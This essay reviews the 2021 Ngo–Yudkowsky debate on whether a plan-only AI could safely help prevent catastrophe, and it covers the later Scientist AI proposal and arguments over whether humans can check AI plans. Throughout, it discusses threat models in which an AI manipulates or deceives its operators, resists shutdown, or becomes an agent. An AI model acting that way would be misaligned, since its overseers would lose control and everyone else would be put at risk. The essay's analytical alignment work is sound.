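# Can people check an AI's plan to save the world? The Ngo–Yudkowsky dispute

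## September 2021: Ngo proposes an AI that only writes plans

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that does what people intend. Many people who work on it worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about roughly every subject humans can, perhaps far better than they do. One old idea for making such a system safer is to keep it from acting and have it only write down plans or ideas, which people then decide whether to carry out. In September 2021, Richard Ngo proposed several versions of this plan-only AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepted none of them as a solution. Other researchers have continued the argument since.

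Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, counted him among the few transhumanists who started the field in the early 2000s. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky believes that the problem is harder than the field's newer members think and that their clever solutions will fail. MIRI later announced a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ngo came from the policy side. In a later talk with Yudkowsky in the same series, he said that coming up with concrete plans for governing AI was "in some sense" his full-time job.

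That series is the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a set of chatroom logs in which, according to MIRI, its researchers talked with people from other groups working on alignment, forecasting and strategy. Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in order as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 5, 8 and 14 September, with Soares moderating, and Ngo wrote up his own case on 25 September. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others took part in the weeks around and after that. Bensinger edited the logs only lightly, so they show people thinking aloud, and Ngo and Yudkowsky later corrected their own wording and each other's. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to call anything in the logs his "main" argument, because he was answering the points on which one particular person had got stuck and would have answered someone else differently.

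### What the AI would have to do

On 5 September, Ngo opened the discussion by asking Yudkowsky which AIs he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered with a scenario in which AGI exists and its builders can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he thought, only a very few actors would have it for the next 3 months to 2 years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if any of them turned its intelligence up far enough. Somebody would therefore have to use that period to carry out what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, an action taken with the help of an advanced AI and large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with one. As far as he could tell, people couldn't do this unaided, because otherwise they could do it now.

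Yudkowsky's standing example was to build self-replicating machines of molecular size, release them into the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems train and run. He did not recommend this. It would take an enormous amount of alignment work, and he said he had another act in mind that was easier to align but just as politically unacceptable. He used "melt all GPUs" to illustrate how much power was required, and he could tell anyone outraged by it that he did not plan to do it.

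On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question of how much power that is, and Yudkowsky offered a non-political test. He counts an AI as a "powerful AI" if it can build a system that makes two strawberries, identical at the level of cells but not molecules, and puts them on a plate. He compared this to inventing a whole engineering discipline in a field that lacks detailed simulations that need little computing power.

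Ngo thought that the talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to argue within that framing. The AI's plan therefore had to be strong enough to change what every other AI developer in the world could do. An AI that only wrote plans for better bus timetables might be safe, but it would be irrelevant to this argument.

### The tool AI exchange of 2012

Yudkowsky had met the idea before. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part in which he complains that the institute neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could but had no "utility" that it sought to maximise. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs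 Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to a discussion Karnofsky had with the programmer Jaan Tallinn in 2011.

*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool AI and agent AI. A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. It then summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. In the post's example, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and the AI finds two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might start on the first, whereas a tool shows its user both and lets them choose.

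Yudkowsky replied that tool AI has safety problems of its own, and that anyone trying to build a safe AGI already had to study it alongside other designs. Under Karnofsky's definitions, the tool and the agent both start by searching for the action that maximises P. That search could cause trouble in either one, so whatever safety the tool has must come from the person who decides whether to act on its answer. Much of what Ngo added nine years later was meant to make the search itself less worrying.

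### From a research assistant to a planner

Ngo developed his proposal in stages, often in answer to an objection. He began by saying that he was less worried than Yudkowsky partly because "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work", and he suggested a pivotal act in which an AI would make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. People would then use its findings to align later, stronger systems. Ngo thought this would be safer because research seemed to him to be a matter of "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied at once that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call the task.

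So Ngo turned from the task to the kind of AI that might do it. He found it plausible that people would build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are "significantly less agentic". He admitted that the word was vague, and in his summary he explained agency as having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought a system that learns mainly by making predictions would lack much of the mental machinery humans use to pursue goals, and would be safer because it would have little tendency to pursue goals of its own.

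Ngo gave three examples. The first was an AI that proves theorems far beyond human level but has no goals about the real world. The second does science from data such as a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, which is very different from the sights and sounds a creature takes in as it moves around, and it might have very little awareness of being an AI in training. The third runs experiments over hours or days and is excellent at finding patterns in the results, but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a week or a month, because its builders never trained it to remember for that long. Such a system could reason powerfully but still be unable to carry out a long plan.

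Ngo proposed the plan-only AI on 8 September. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a part of an AI that makes much better plans than any human but is purely "epistemic", concerned only with knowing. Yudkowsky did not see what the word could mean for something that searches through possible futures and picks out the high-scoring ones. Ngo answered that it might not carry out its plans: "it just writes them down for humans to look at." The safety comes partly from the AI not acting on its plans, as it did for Karnofsky, but Ngo wanted more than that. He pointed to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. It does not choose which objects to recognise in order to bring something about, and he asked why a planning system could not be equally disinterested about which plans it puts out.

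After a break, Ngo refined the idea. He imagined a planner that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan for reaching the goal from that situation. The plan would work if the situation were real, so the planner has to reason about consequences to write it. Ngo distinguished this planner from an agent that is trying to achieve goals in its actual situation. In these talks, "consequentialism" means searching for actions or plans because of the outcomes they lead to, not the ethical theory. Ngo's own summary described it as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. The planner would have only the skill. Yudkowsky allowed that this version might be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it, but said it would still be dangerous.

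Ngo next proposed restricting the plan itself. He suggested that a plan for people to carry out has a cooperative part, which solves the problem they set, and an adversarial part, which manipulates them. Builders might shrink the adversarial part by training the system so that only a plan's broad details get through, or by limiting its output to a short, high-level description. He hoped the system could spend 99% of its time solving the problem and 1% manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, though he did not think the two parts differ in kind or could be separated.

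Another variant changes what the system aims at, rather than the length of the plan. On 5 September Ngo suggested training an AI on a lot of data that rewards obedience. He guessed that obedience might then bind it about as strongly as the survival instinct binds humans, which he noted is not absolute. In November Shah, who was summarising the debate for a newsletter, described a version of this as making effective plans where the goals are about properties of the plans themselves, such as deference to the user, rather than outcomes in the world. Ngo corrected the wording to systems whose "primary aim" is to produce plans with certain properties, which need not be only about outcomes.

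### Why he thought it might work

Ngo's argument starts with how humans evolved. They lived in harsh surroundings where surviving took constant physical activity, and in social groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. The genome is also too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours general and self-directed learners. Developers need not train an AI under these conditions. If it spends its training answering questions and hardly interacts with the physical world, many of the traits that help a creature achieve goals there would earn it little reward, so training would do little to develop them.

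Ngo used chimpanzees to illustrate the point in his written case of 25 September. He imagined an AI that had learned only to answer questions and did so at human level. Getting it to match humans at a range of real-world tasks without specific training, he argued, would be more like teaching chimps to do science than like teaching adult humans to reason about a new subject. He thought chimps had fairly general intelligence that was never directed at science. Beth Barnes, another participant, was not persuaded, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much closer to each other than living among chimps is to doing science. Her doubt is fair, and it applies most strongly to the planner, since an AI that can predict the results of an action already has a good part of what it needs to choose one.

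Ngo's evidence from existing machines was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It could do a number of reasoning tasks while "still not being very agentic", and it became incoherent when it ran for long. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had been able to learn to reason only after training on tasks in complex simulated environments. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's abilities to a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and did not expect that kind of system to become a true AGI just by getting bigger. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence, because he thought anything that memorises enough patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level.

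In his written case, Ngo acknowledged that all of this depends on how developers choose to train their systems. He distinguished learning from text, code and video, learning from rewards on bounded tasks, and learning from rewards for long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGIs that get their abilities mainly from long-term goals. He thought that danger was a long way off, because real-world feedback over long periods comes slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky disagreed that such environments are hard to make. Before then, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research, much as earlier systems had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected those tasks to need.

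Ngo conceded that people can say little about how an extremely advanced system would do its work, and have to reason from the work itself. But his argument was about the earliest systems able to make plans and do research beyond humanity's reach, which he expected to be only somewhat above human level. He noted that humans pursue outcomes far from perfectly, and that their goals and styles of reasoning vary a great deal with the culture that raises them. Early AGIs might be just as irregular, in ways that training could influence. On 14 September Soares said he thought Ngo was hoping for a "half-capable" period, between pattern-memorisers and truly dangerous planners, in which people learn practical alignment and may even save the world before the dangerous planners arrive. Ngo gave this a thumbs-up. In the later discussion of science, he added that people would find ever cleverer ways to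 get more work out of narrow systems, and that discovery might depend on flashes of insight from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' later effects.

### What he did not claim

Ngo never specified a plan. Yudkowsky asked him more than once what the AI would write that could save the world, and on 8 September Ngo answered that he was "not envisaging a particular planning output" and was trying to clarify his thinking about consequentialism. He did mention two pivotal acts besides alignment research. An AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without suspecting each other of racing in secret, or it might supply arguments and demonstrations frightening enough to make the key decision-makers hold back AI progress. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring was politically hopeless and the persuasion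 was a form of superhuman manipulation, and Ngo chose not to pursue either. The lack of a specific plan is the largest weakness in Ngo's case. His hope depends on the AI not having to be very capable, and nobody can say how capable it would have to be without knowing what plan it has to write.

Ngo thought such systems could still be dangerous. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in the series, includes the emails in which Shah checked his summary with both men. Shah had written that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because humans would act only on the plans that save it. "I don't endorse this," Ngo replied. He thought plenty of humans would be willing to use narrow systems for things that could destroy the world. He also disliked the word "narrow", since he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general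 one that only answers questions. By the end of his written case, he was more worried about AI than he had been before the debate, mostly because the political measures he had hoped for now looked too hard. Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he expected.

Letting humans choose therefore doesn't protect anyone from people who want the harmful plan. Even with careful, well-meaning people in charge, the proposal works only if an AI can produce such a strong plan without the process being dangerous, and if the people who read the plan can tell whether it is good. Ngo had recognized the second difficulty on the first day. When Yudkowsky asked him to guess why science is harder than proving theorems, he said that a machine can check a proof, whereas humans have to understand and judge a scientific solution. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor.

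## Autumn 2021: is producing the plan already dangerous?

Yudkowsky objected to the proposal for a plan-only AI because he thought the danger comes from how much work it takes to find a plan that could save the world, and that having people carry out the plan removes little of that danger. He argued this in several ways in September 2021, and Soares restated it in notes he wrote between the second and third talks. Some steps of the argument hold for any plan that works, but Ngo had more reason to doubt the others, which are forecasts about what kind of AI current training methods will produce.

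### What working plans have in common

A plan is a set of actions meant to lead to some outcome. To find a good one, something has to go through possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and keep the ones whose results score well. Yudkowsky called this process consequentialism, and he thought it was present whatever did the searching. He sometimes asked people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine. The time machine has no mind and outputs whatever will in fact result in more paperclips later. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search will find that fact.

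When Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be as disinterested as the visual cortex, Yudkowsky said he was asking for "nonwet water". Ngo had expected a different objection, that an AI trained on people's feedback would learn to write plans that get approved instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI would still be steering towards an outcome, people pressing "approve". But even if training avoided this problem and the AI wrote exactly the plans its users wanted, he argued, those plans would still lead to particular outcomes when people followed them, and something would still have had to search for them.

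Putting a person between the AI and the world doesn't change what the search selected. Yudkowsky's example was a superintelligence that designs molecular machines. It could send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins, or people could read the sequences and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety. The sequences are the same either way, but the person typing can decide not to send the email, which makes the arrangement safer if that person can tell a harmful sequence from a harmless one.

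Yudkowsky conceded that Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations might be safer, because it wouldn't be optimising our universe. But he said training might not produce it, just as natural selection rewarded humans for having descendants without making them care only about that. He also warned that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imagined situation might do the same in the real one. And he argued that if someone describes the actual world to the planner as its hypothetical, it becomes a planner for the actual world without any change inside it.

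Soares expected some readers to object that such a planner only describes plans, whereas a dangerous agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the two differ, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous agent, meaning that a short instruction could pass its output to something able to act.

In his review of January 2022, Scott Alexander explained this with an imaginary program called GPT-∞, which is like GPT-3 but perfect at continuing any text. If someone gives it the opening of a paper that solved the alignment problem, it writes the real solution. If someone asks it to continue an account of what a malevolent superintelligent agent did in our present situation, it gets that right too. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and lacks only a connection from the model to its output. Alexander feared that training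 could make the connection by accident if behaving like the agent earned more reward than behaving like a tool. The thought experiment is a good argument that a perfect predictor would have the knowledge an agent needs, but Alexander gave no evidence of how likely training is to connect that knowledge to the output.

In his notes of 12 September, Soares imagined a plan for gaining wealth and acclaim by founding a startup. Most such plans would fail. One that succeeded nearly every time would have to include ways of recognising and responding to competitors, perhaps with superhumanly good analyses of their psychology and weaknesses. Soares thought such a plan was frightening whatever had written it, because it must contain ways of getting back on course after almost any obstacle, and these could serve any goal. Letting people and an AI revise the plan together as events unfold doesn't avoid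 this, because a joint process that works must also keep correcting its course.

He extended the point with Yudkowsky's comparison of a good plan to a laser. In a clumsy plan the steps undo each other, as when someone trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. In a plan strong enough to force history into a narrow band of outcomes, the steps reinforce each other like the photons in a laser beam. To hit a distant target, the beam also has to refocus in fog and get past mirrors. But shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its aims is like putting up a mirror. The builders want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except these. Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" under this and recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days on increasingly complicated designs for a system that would let its operators shut it down, all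 of which failed.

The analogy works best for a plan that is already under way. A written plan can't stop its reader from ignoring it, and a planner scored only on whether its plan would succeed if followed doesn't score higher by getting anyone to follow it. Ngo was trying to draw this distinction, and it holds. However, a plan to stop every other AI developer has to succeed against people who will try to block it. Steps that defeat those people could also defeat the plan's own operators if they changed their minds halfway through.

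Ngo had also hoped to make the planner safer by having it output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could already write a program that safely prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He asked why people hadn't thought of a short plan themselves if they could follow it. He argued that finding the plan was dangerous if it took a deep understanding of many complicated things in the world, and that a plan which didn't take such understanding was probably too weak to save anyone. This is a serious difficulty for Ngo, who had no example of such a plan. But the argument holds only if a plan people can't find takes broad and dangerous knowledge to find, and whether an AI could have deep knowledge of one subject without the rest depends on how training works.

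### What training is likely to produce

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that drives red cars. An AI trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue ones, even if it never saw a blue car in training, because the two skills are nearly the same. Its builders may hope to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the ability. He thought planning, science and manipulating people were related in a similar way, though less obviously. Humans can design cars, for example, even though no part of the brain evolved for that as the visual cortex did for sight. He also pointed out that GPT-3 generalised across more subjects, with a simpler design, than even he had argued for in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each field.

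Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who don't know how a skill works will predictably think it is more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo answered that people who don't know the mechanisms also tend to lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more ready to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. Ignorance of the mechanisms therefore doesn't support either man's position over the other's.

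In his written case of 25 September, Ngo offered another explanation of why humans are so versatile. He doubted that they had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because the brains are so similar and the time was short. He credited bigger brains, a rich culture to grow up in, and small changes in motivation and attention that help children learn from others. In what he called "a pretty weird thought experiment", he then imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimps, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimps are to physical survival. He claimed that it would be superhuman at scientific research, though nobody can test this directly. If so, an AI could get very good at science without the general ability Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky had trouble picturing such a creature and didn't expect anything like it to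 come about in practice.

The same disagreement lay behind their exchange about Ngo's hope that an AI's work would be 99% problem-solving and 1% manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. For the AI to be safe, that share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought. He also doubted that the AI would divide its work this way, because a system that selects outputs for the paperclips they lead to would treat running a factory and deceiving the people nearby as the same kind of output. Ngo thought the two categories might still emerge from training, just as evolution made moving around and thinking different activities for humans.

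Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as holding that "no training regime" leads to the 99/1 split. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the training methods people would come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world. He made similar corrections throughout the talks, repeatedly adding "by default". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He was therefore predicting that a dangerous planner would be easier to stumble upon and would come first, not that a safe one was impossible. That prediction is about the order of discoveries, so reflecting on what a plan is can't settle it.

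Ngo suggested assessing this forecast by asking how much extra reward an AI that engineers molecular machines would earn in training by starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans acquired nuclear power even though reactors had never helped their ancestors to reproduce. Chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals had favoured the same genes that later enabled people to build reactors. Ngo thought this happened only because every human generation has to learn its goals afresh. They left the subject there, but it deserved more discussion because researchers could measure something like Ngo's quantity in real systems.

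The one measurement they discussed concerned Ngo's idea of an AI scientist that loses track of what it is doing after a few days. Yudkowsky counted limits on memory among the obvious ways to reduce the danger, though he didn't think all such measures together would make the AI safe. He mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) but could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one. Training may therefore limit an AI's memory less than it appears to.

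They also differed over how capable the planner would be. Yudkowsky thought the human irregularities that Ngo expected in early systems were already starting to subside in people like Einstein and John von Neumann. He also thought a pivotal act required an AI noticeably better than humans at engineering molecular machines, because if humans were good enough, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it.

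Much of this persuaded Alexander. He had earlier found Eric Drexler's case for tool AIs convincing, but Yudkowsky's side of the debate changed his mind. He still acknowledged that tools had a good record. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter had speculated that an AI able to beat the best humans at chess would also be smart enough to give up chess for philosophy, but chess programs didn't turn out that way. Alexander ended up believing that an AI built only to answer questions can become an agent by accident, but he couldn't say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. When he asked Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that something which seems 99% certain to work, even to a great pessimist, has perhaps a 50% chance in real life, and that something an optimist gives 60% has less than 1%. That is a reason to distrust safety schemes in general, but it doesn't answer Alexander's question about how often training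 would turn a planner into an agent.

### The exception for proofs

The one kind of output Yudkowsky would have been glad to ask an AI for was a mathematical proof. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humanity gives them a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It might then be possible to save the world with a shallow mind that had memorised huge numbers of patterns from mathematical proofs and searched through them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, or that he could build even this AI without killing everybody. But he said that if a proof alone could be a pivotal act, finding it would immediately become the obvious line of research. He told Ngo that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal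 act that needed only a proof.

Ngo hoped that science would be similar enough to mathematics for the exception to cover it. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science was harder than mathematics. The first was Ngo's own guess, that people have to judge the results. The second was that scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so the AI has to model it. The third was that science usually needs experiments. To design one, an AI has to search for a set-up whose results will distinguish between rival hypotheses, which means planning for particular effects in the world.

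Ngo thought both modelling the world and acting on it were matters of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a scientist needs to influence the world much less than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to do any of it. He argued that making a single mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would be nearly as hard as making a hundred million. He granted that an AI which only studied data it had no part in collecting might be less dangerous than one that runs experiments, though more dangerous than one that does pure mathematics, but he again knew of no pivotal act for which such an AI would be enough.

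In a later talk, Yudkowsky described what he thought inventing molecular machines would take. An inventor has to discard generalisations that earlier answers relied on, find new ways to represent the questions, and work out which questions to ask and how to answer them, all in fields that are impractical to simulate a billion times for training. He asked why something that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. Ngo thought discovery might depend on flashes of insight. Yudkowsky replied that these come to people who were looking in the right places, guided by intuitions that past success and failure had trained. He could imagine being wrong if an AI did science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he didn't expect it.

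This distinction limits how much AI's later success in mathematics can count against him. In September 2021 he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem about numbers, before the world ends. He was much less comfortable with an AI that designs molecular machines. His view allowed for superhuman mathematics from the start, so such mathematics can't refute it unless the same systems also do broad, experimental science without becoming dangerous.

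Ngo finished his written case more worried about AI but still unconvinced about consequentialism. The later discussion of molecular machines made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump in ability. He found it fairly persuasive that a program like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the inventor's work. The discussion also made him expect the jump to come later, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow systems.

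### Scientist AI

The fullest later version of Ngo's hope is the "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of acting in it. A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The design keeps the intelligence, greatly limits the ability to act, and is meant to have no goals.

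A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights them by how plausible they are. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true according to those theories. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. For any question there is one correct probability given the world model, and training pushes the machine towards it. Ngo's planner has to choose among many possible plans, so it could choose one that serves some other purpose. But a perfectly trained Scientist AI couldn't change an answer to influence the reader without giving the wrong probability.

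A truthful prediction can still change the world, as when an election forecast sways voters. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the machine about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. This resembles Ngo's hypothetical planner, but the builders choose the hypothetical to keep the AI's own influence out of the answer. Bengio and colleagues also argue that probabilities alone can be used to design good experiments, without an agent trained to pursue rewards. If that works at the level of difficulty Yudkowsky had in mind, it would answer the last of his reasons for thinking science is harder than mathematics.

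The guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite computing power. Bengio and colleagues say that a real network will only approximate the right probabilities and that training may miss good theories. They expect more computing power to make the machine more accurate and therefore safer, but to make agents more dangerous. Like Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, this is a forecast about training, and their paper supports it with theory and a research plan rather than a finished system.

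Even a perfect Scientist AI would not remove the step in Yudkowsky's argument that follows from what a plan is. Suppose it honestly estimates how likely a given plan is to prevent an AI catastrophe. To get a strong plan, somebody still has to suggest a great many candidates and keep those with the highest estimates. That process selects actions for their outcomes, even though no single part of it wants anything. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions will be most successful. They also warn that a user could turn their machine into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back what happened. This is very close to the single line of code that Yudkowsky had warned about. Bengio and colleagues also note that the leading AI companies are already concentrating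 on building agents.

They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate how likely a question or answer is to cause harm, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. The copy has to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. The design explains more carefully than Ngo does how a machine could know a great deal without having goals. But once people use it to find powerful plans, their safety again depends on something being able to recognise a bad plan.

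## From late 2021 to 2025: can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

If an AI's search for a plan can turn up something harmful, the people who read the plan are the last protection. In September 2021, Yudkowsky said little about whether they could catch the harm. When Ngo asked him on the first day whether AI alignment research would be dangerous because people would find it hard to oversee, he described the dangerous subjects the AI would have to think about. Later that day, the two agreed that the need for human judges was one thing that made science harder than mathematics, and moved on. Over the next nine months, Yudkowsky developed this point into a separate objection, that nobody could check a plan strong enough to save the world.

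### How the objection grew

On 6 November 2021, in a conversation recorded in Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky complained that optimists describe helpful AIs so vaguely that they can picture a strong AI when asked about its power and a weak one when asked about its safety. His own example was an AI that sends megabytes of instructions to small manipulators, which repeat them to lay trillions of atoms in place. Such an AI is obviously powerful, but "no human could possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do".

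He asked Shah what a safely narrow AI would do for alignment research. Shah suggested AIs that label parts of a neural network in terms people can understand, rewrite a network as readable computer code, or search for inputs on which another AI would behave badly. People could check such an input by running the other AI on it. Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools and didn't expect them to be enough. He said better tools would give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop planning that. He thought "AIs helping us with alignment" could also mean reviewing the literature, which he considered safe but too weak, or handing over a textbook from the future, which he considered strong enough but deadly. Shah agreed that it was good to distinguish these meanings, and said he meant the tools.

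In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. The thirtieth item is his argument about checking:

1. A pivotal act has to be something people can't already go and do.
2. To find one, an AI must work out something about the world that people don't know. At the very least, it knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want.
3. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the actions will lead to.
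4. If people could fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before carrying it out, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field, and so too weak to find a pivotal act.
5. Therefore, no plan can both save the world and be simple enough for people to check first.

Nearby items support the third step. A plan takes effect through the real world, which nobody understands completely. Yudkowsky compared the plan's readers to thirteenth-century people looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know. He thought human minds were another poorly understood domain in which a superintelligence could do things that looked like magic.

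The argument's weakest step is the one from not knowing something to being unable to check it. Mathematicians can often follow a proof they could never have found, and Yudkowsky had already made an exception for proofs. The thirteenth-century readers could also build the air conditioner and feel whether it cooled the air. However, people can't test a pivotal act this way. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere in the list that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice.

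The fourth step also sets a higher standard than a careful reader needs. People can approve a plan without understanding all its effects, as long as they know it will work and won't cause a catastrophe. But to know it won't cause a catastrophe, they have to rule out every way it might, which turned out to be the hardest part of the problem in later arguments.

### How clever must a plan be to fool people?

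Shah had already replied to this objection in November 2021, in a draft opinion for his newsletter. He argued that if an AI only states plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise what it will lead to. This raises the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. Shah thought it "non-trivially probable" that measures like this would keep people safe up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act.

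Ngo's argument compares the level of ability at which an AI can write a plan that saves the world with the level at which it can write a plan that fools its readers into destroying the world. If AI reaches the first level first, people can use its plans safely until it reaches the second. Yudkowsky replied that having people carry out the plan was no significant improvement if the plan was meant to be powerful enough to save the world in their hands.

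This reply doesn't show which level comes first. A plan can be powerful and still understandable, and the June 2022 argument is in effect that no plan powerful enough to matter can be understood. Shah needed only a reasonable chance that one can. But he gave no example of an understandable plan that would be enough, and his tools for inspecting neural networks were useful mainly to someone who already thought alignment was easier than Yudkowsky did. He attributed part of the disagreement to their different forecasts. He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually into real planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

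Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list in the same month. He thought the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. He also disliked the idea of a pivotal act. If AI instead helps through many separate pieces of research, people can check each one before relying on it and never have to approve a single enormous plan.

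### Is checking easier than producing?

The best-known support for Christiano's view comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Sudoku is an example. Anyone can check a completed grid by looking along the rows, columns and boxes, but filling in a large one may take a very long search. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution, which would make verification easier than generation for those problems.

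Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than doing it in many fields besides mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff's work in much less time than it takes to do. He also cited NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree about 62% of the time, and both committees can accept a paper that is wrong.

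John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the argument from NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample was the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can correctly determine whether every possible program halts.

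Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't have to accept every program. If he asked for one that halts and got one he couldn't judge, he would "send it back" and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches is difficult, but he could ask for a taller one. Another commenter suggested demanding a proof with each program and rejecting any proof that was too hard to follow.

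This is a good answer to the halting example, because it makes the AI responsible for being clear. But it protects people only if they notice that they don't understand. Wentworth pointed out that an adversary looks for programs that seem clear but aren't. In his view, people find it easier to review papers than to write them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He thought almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either.

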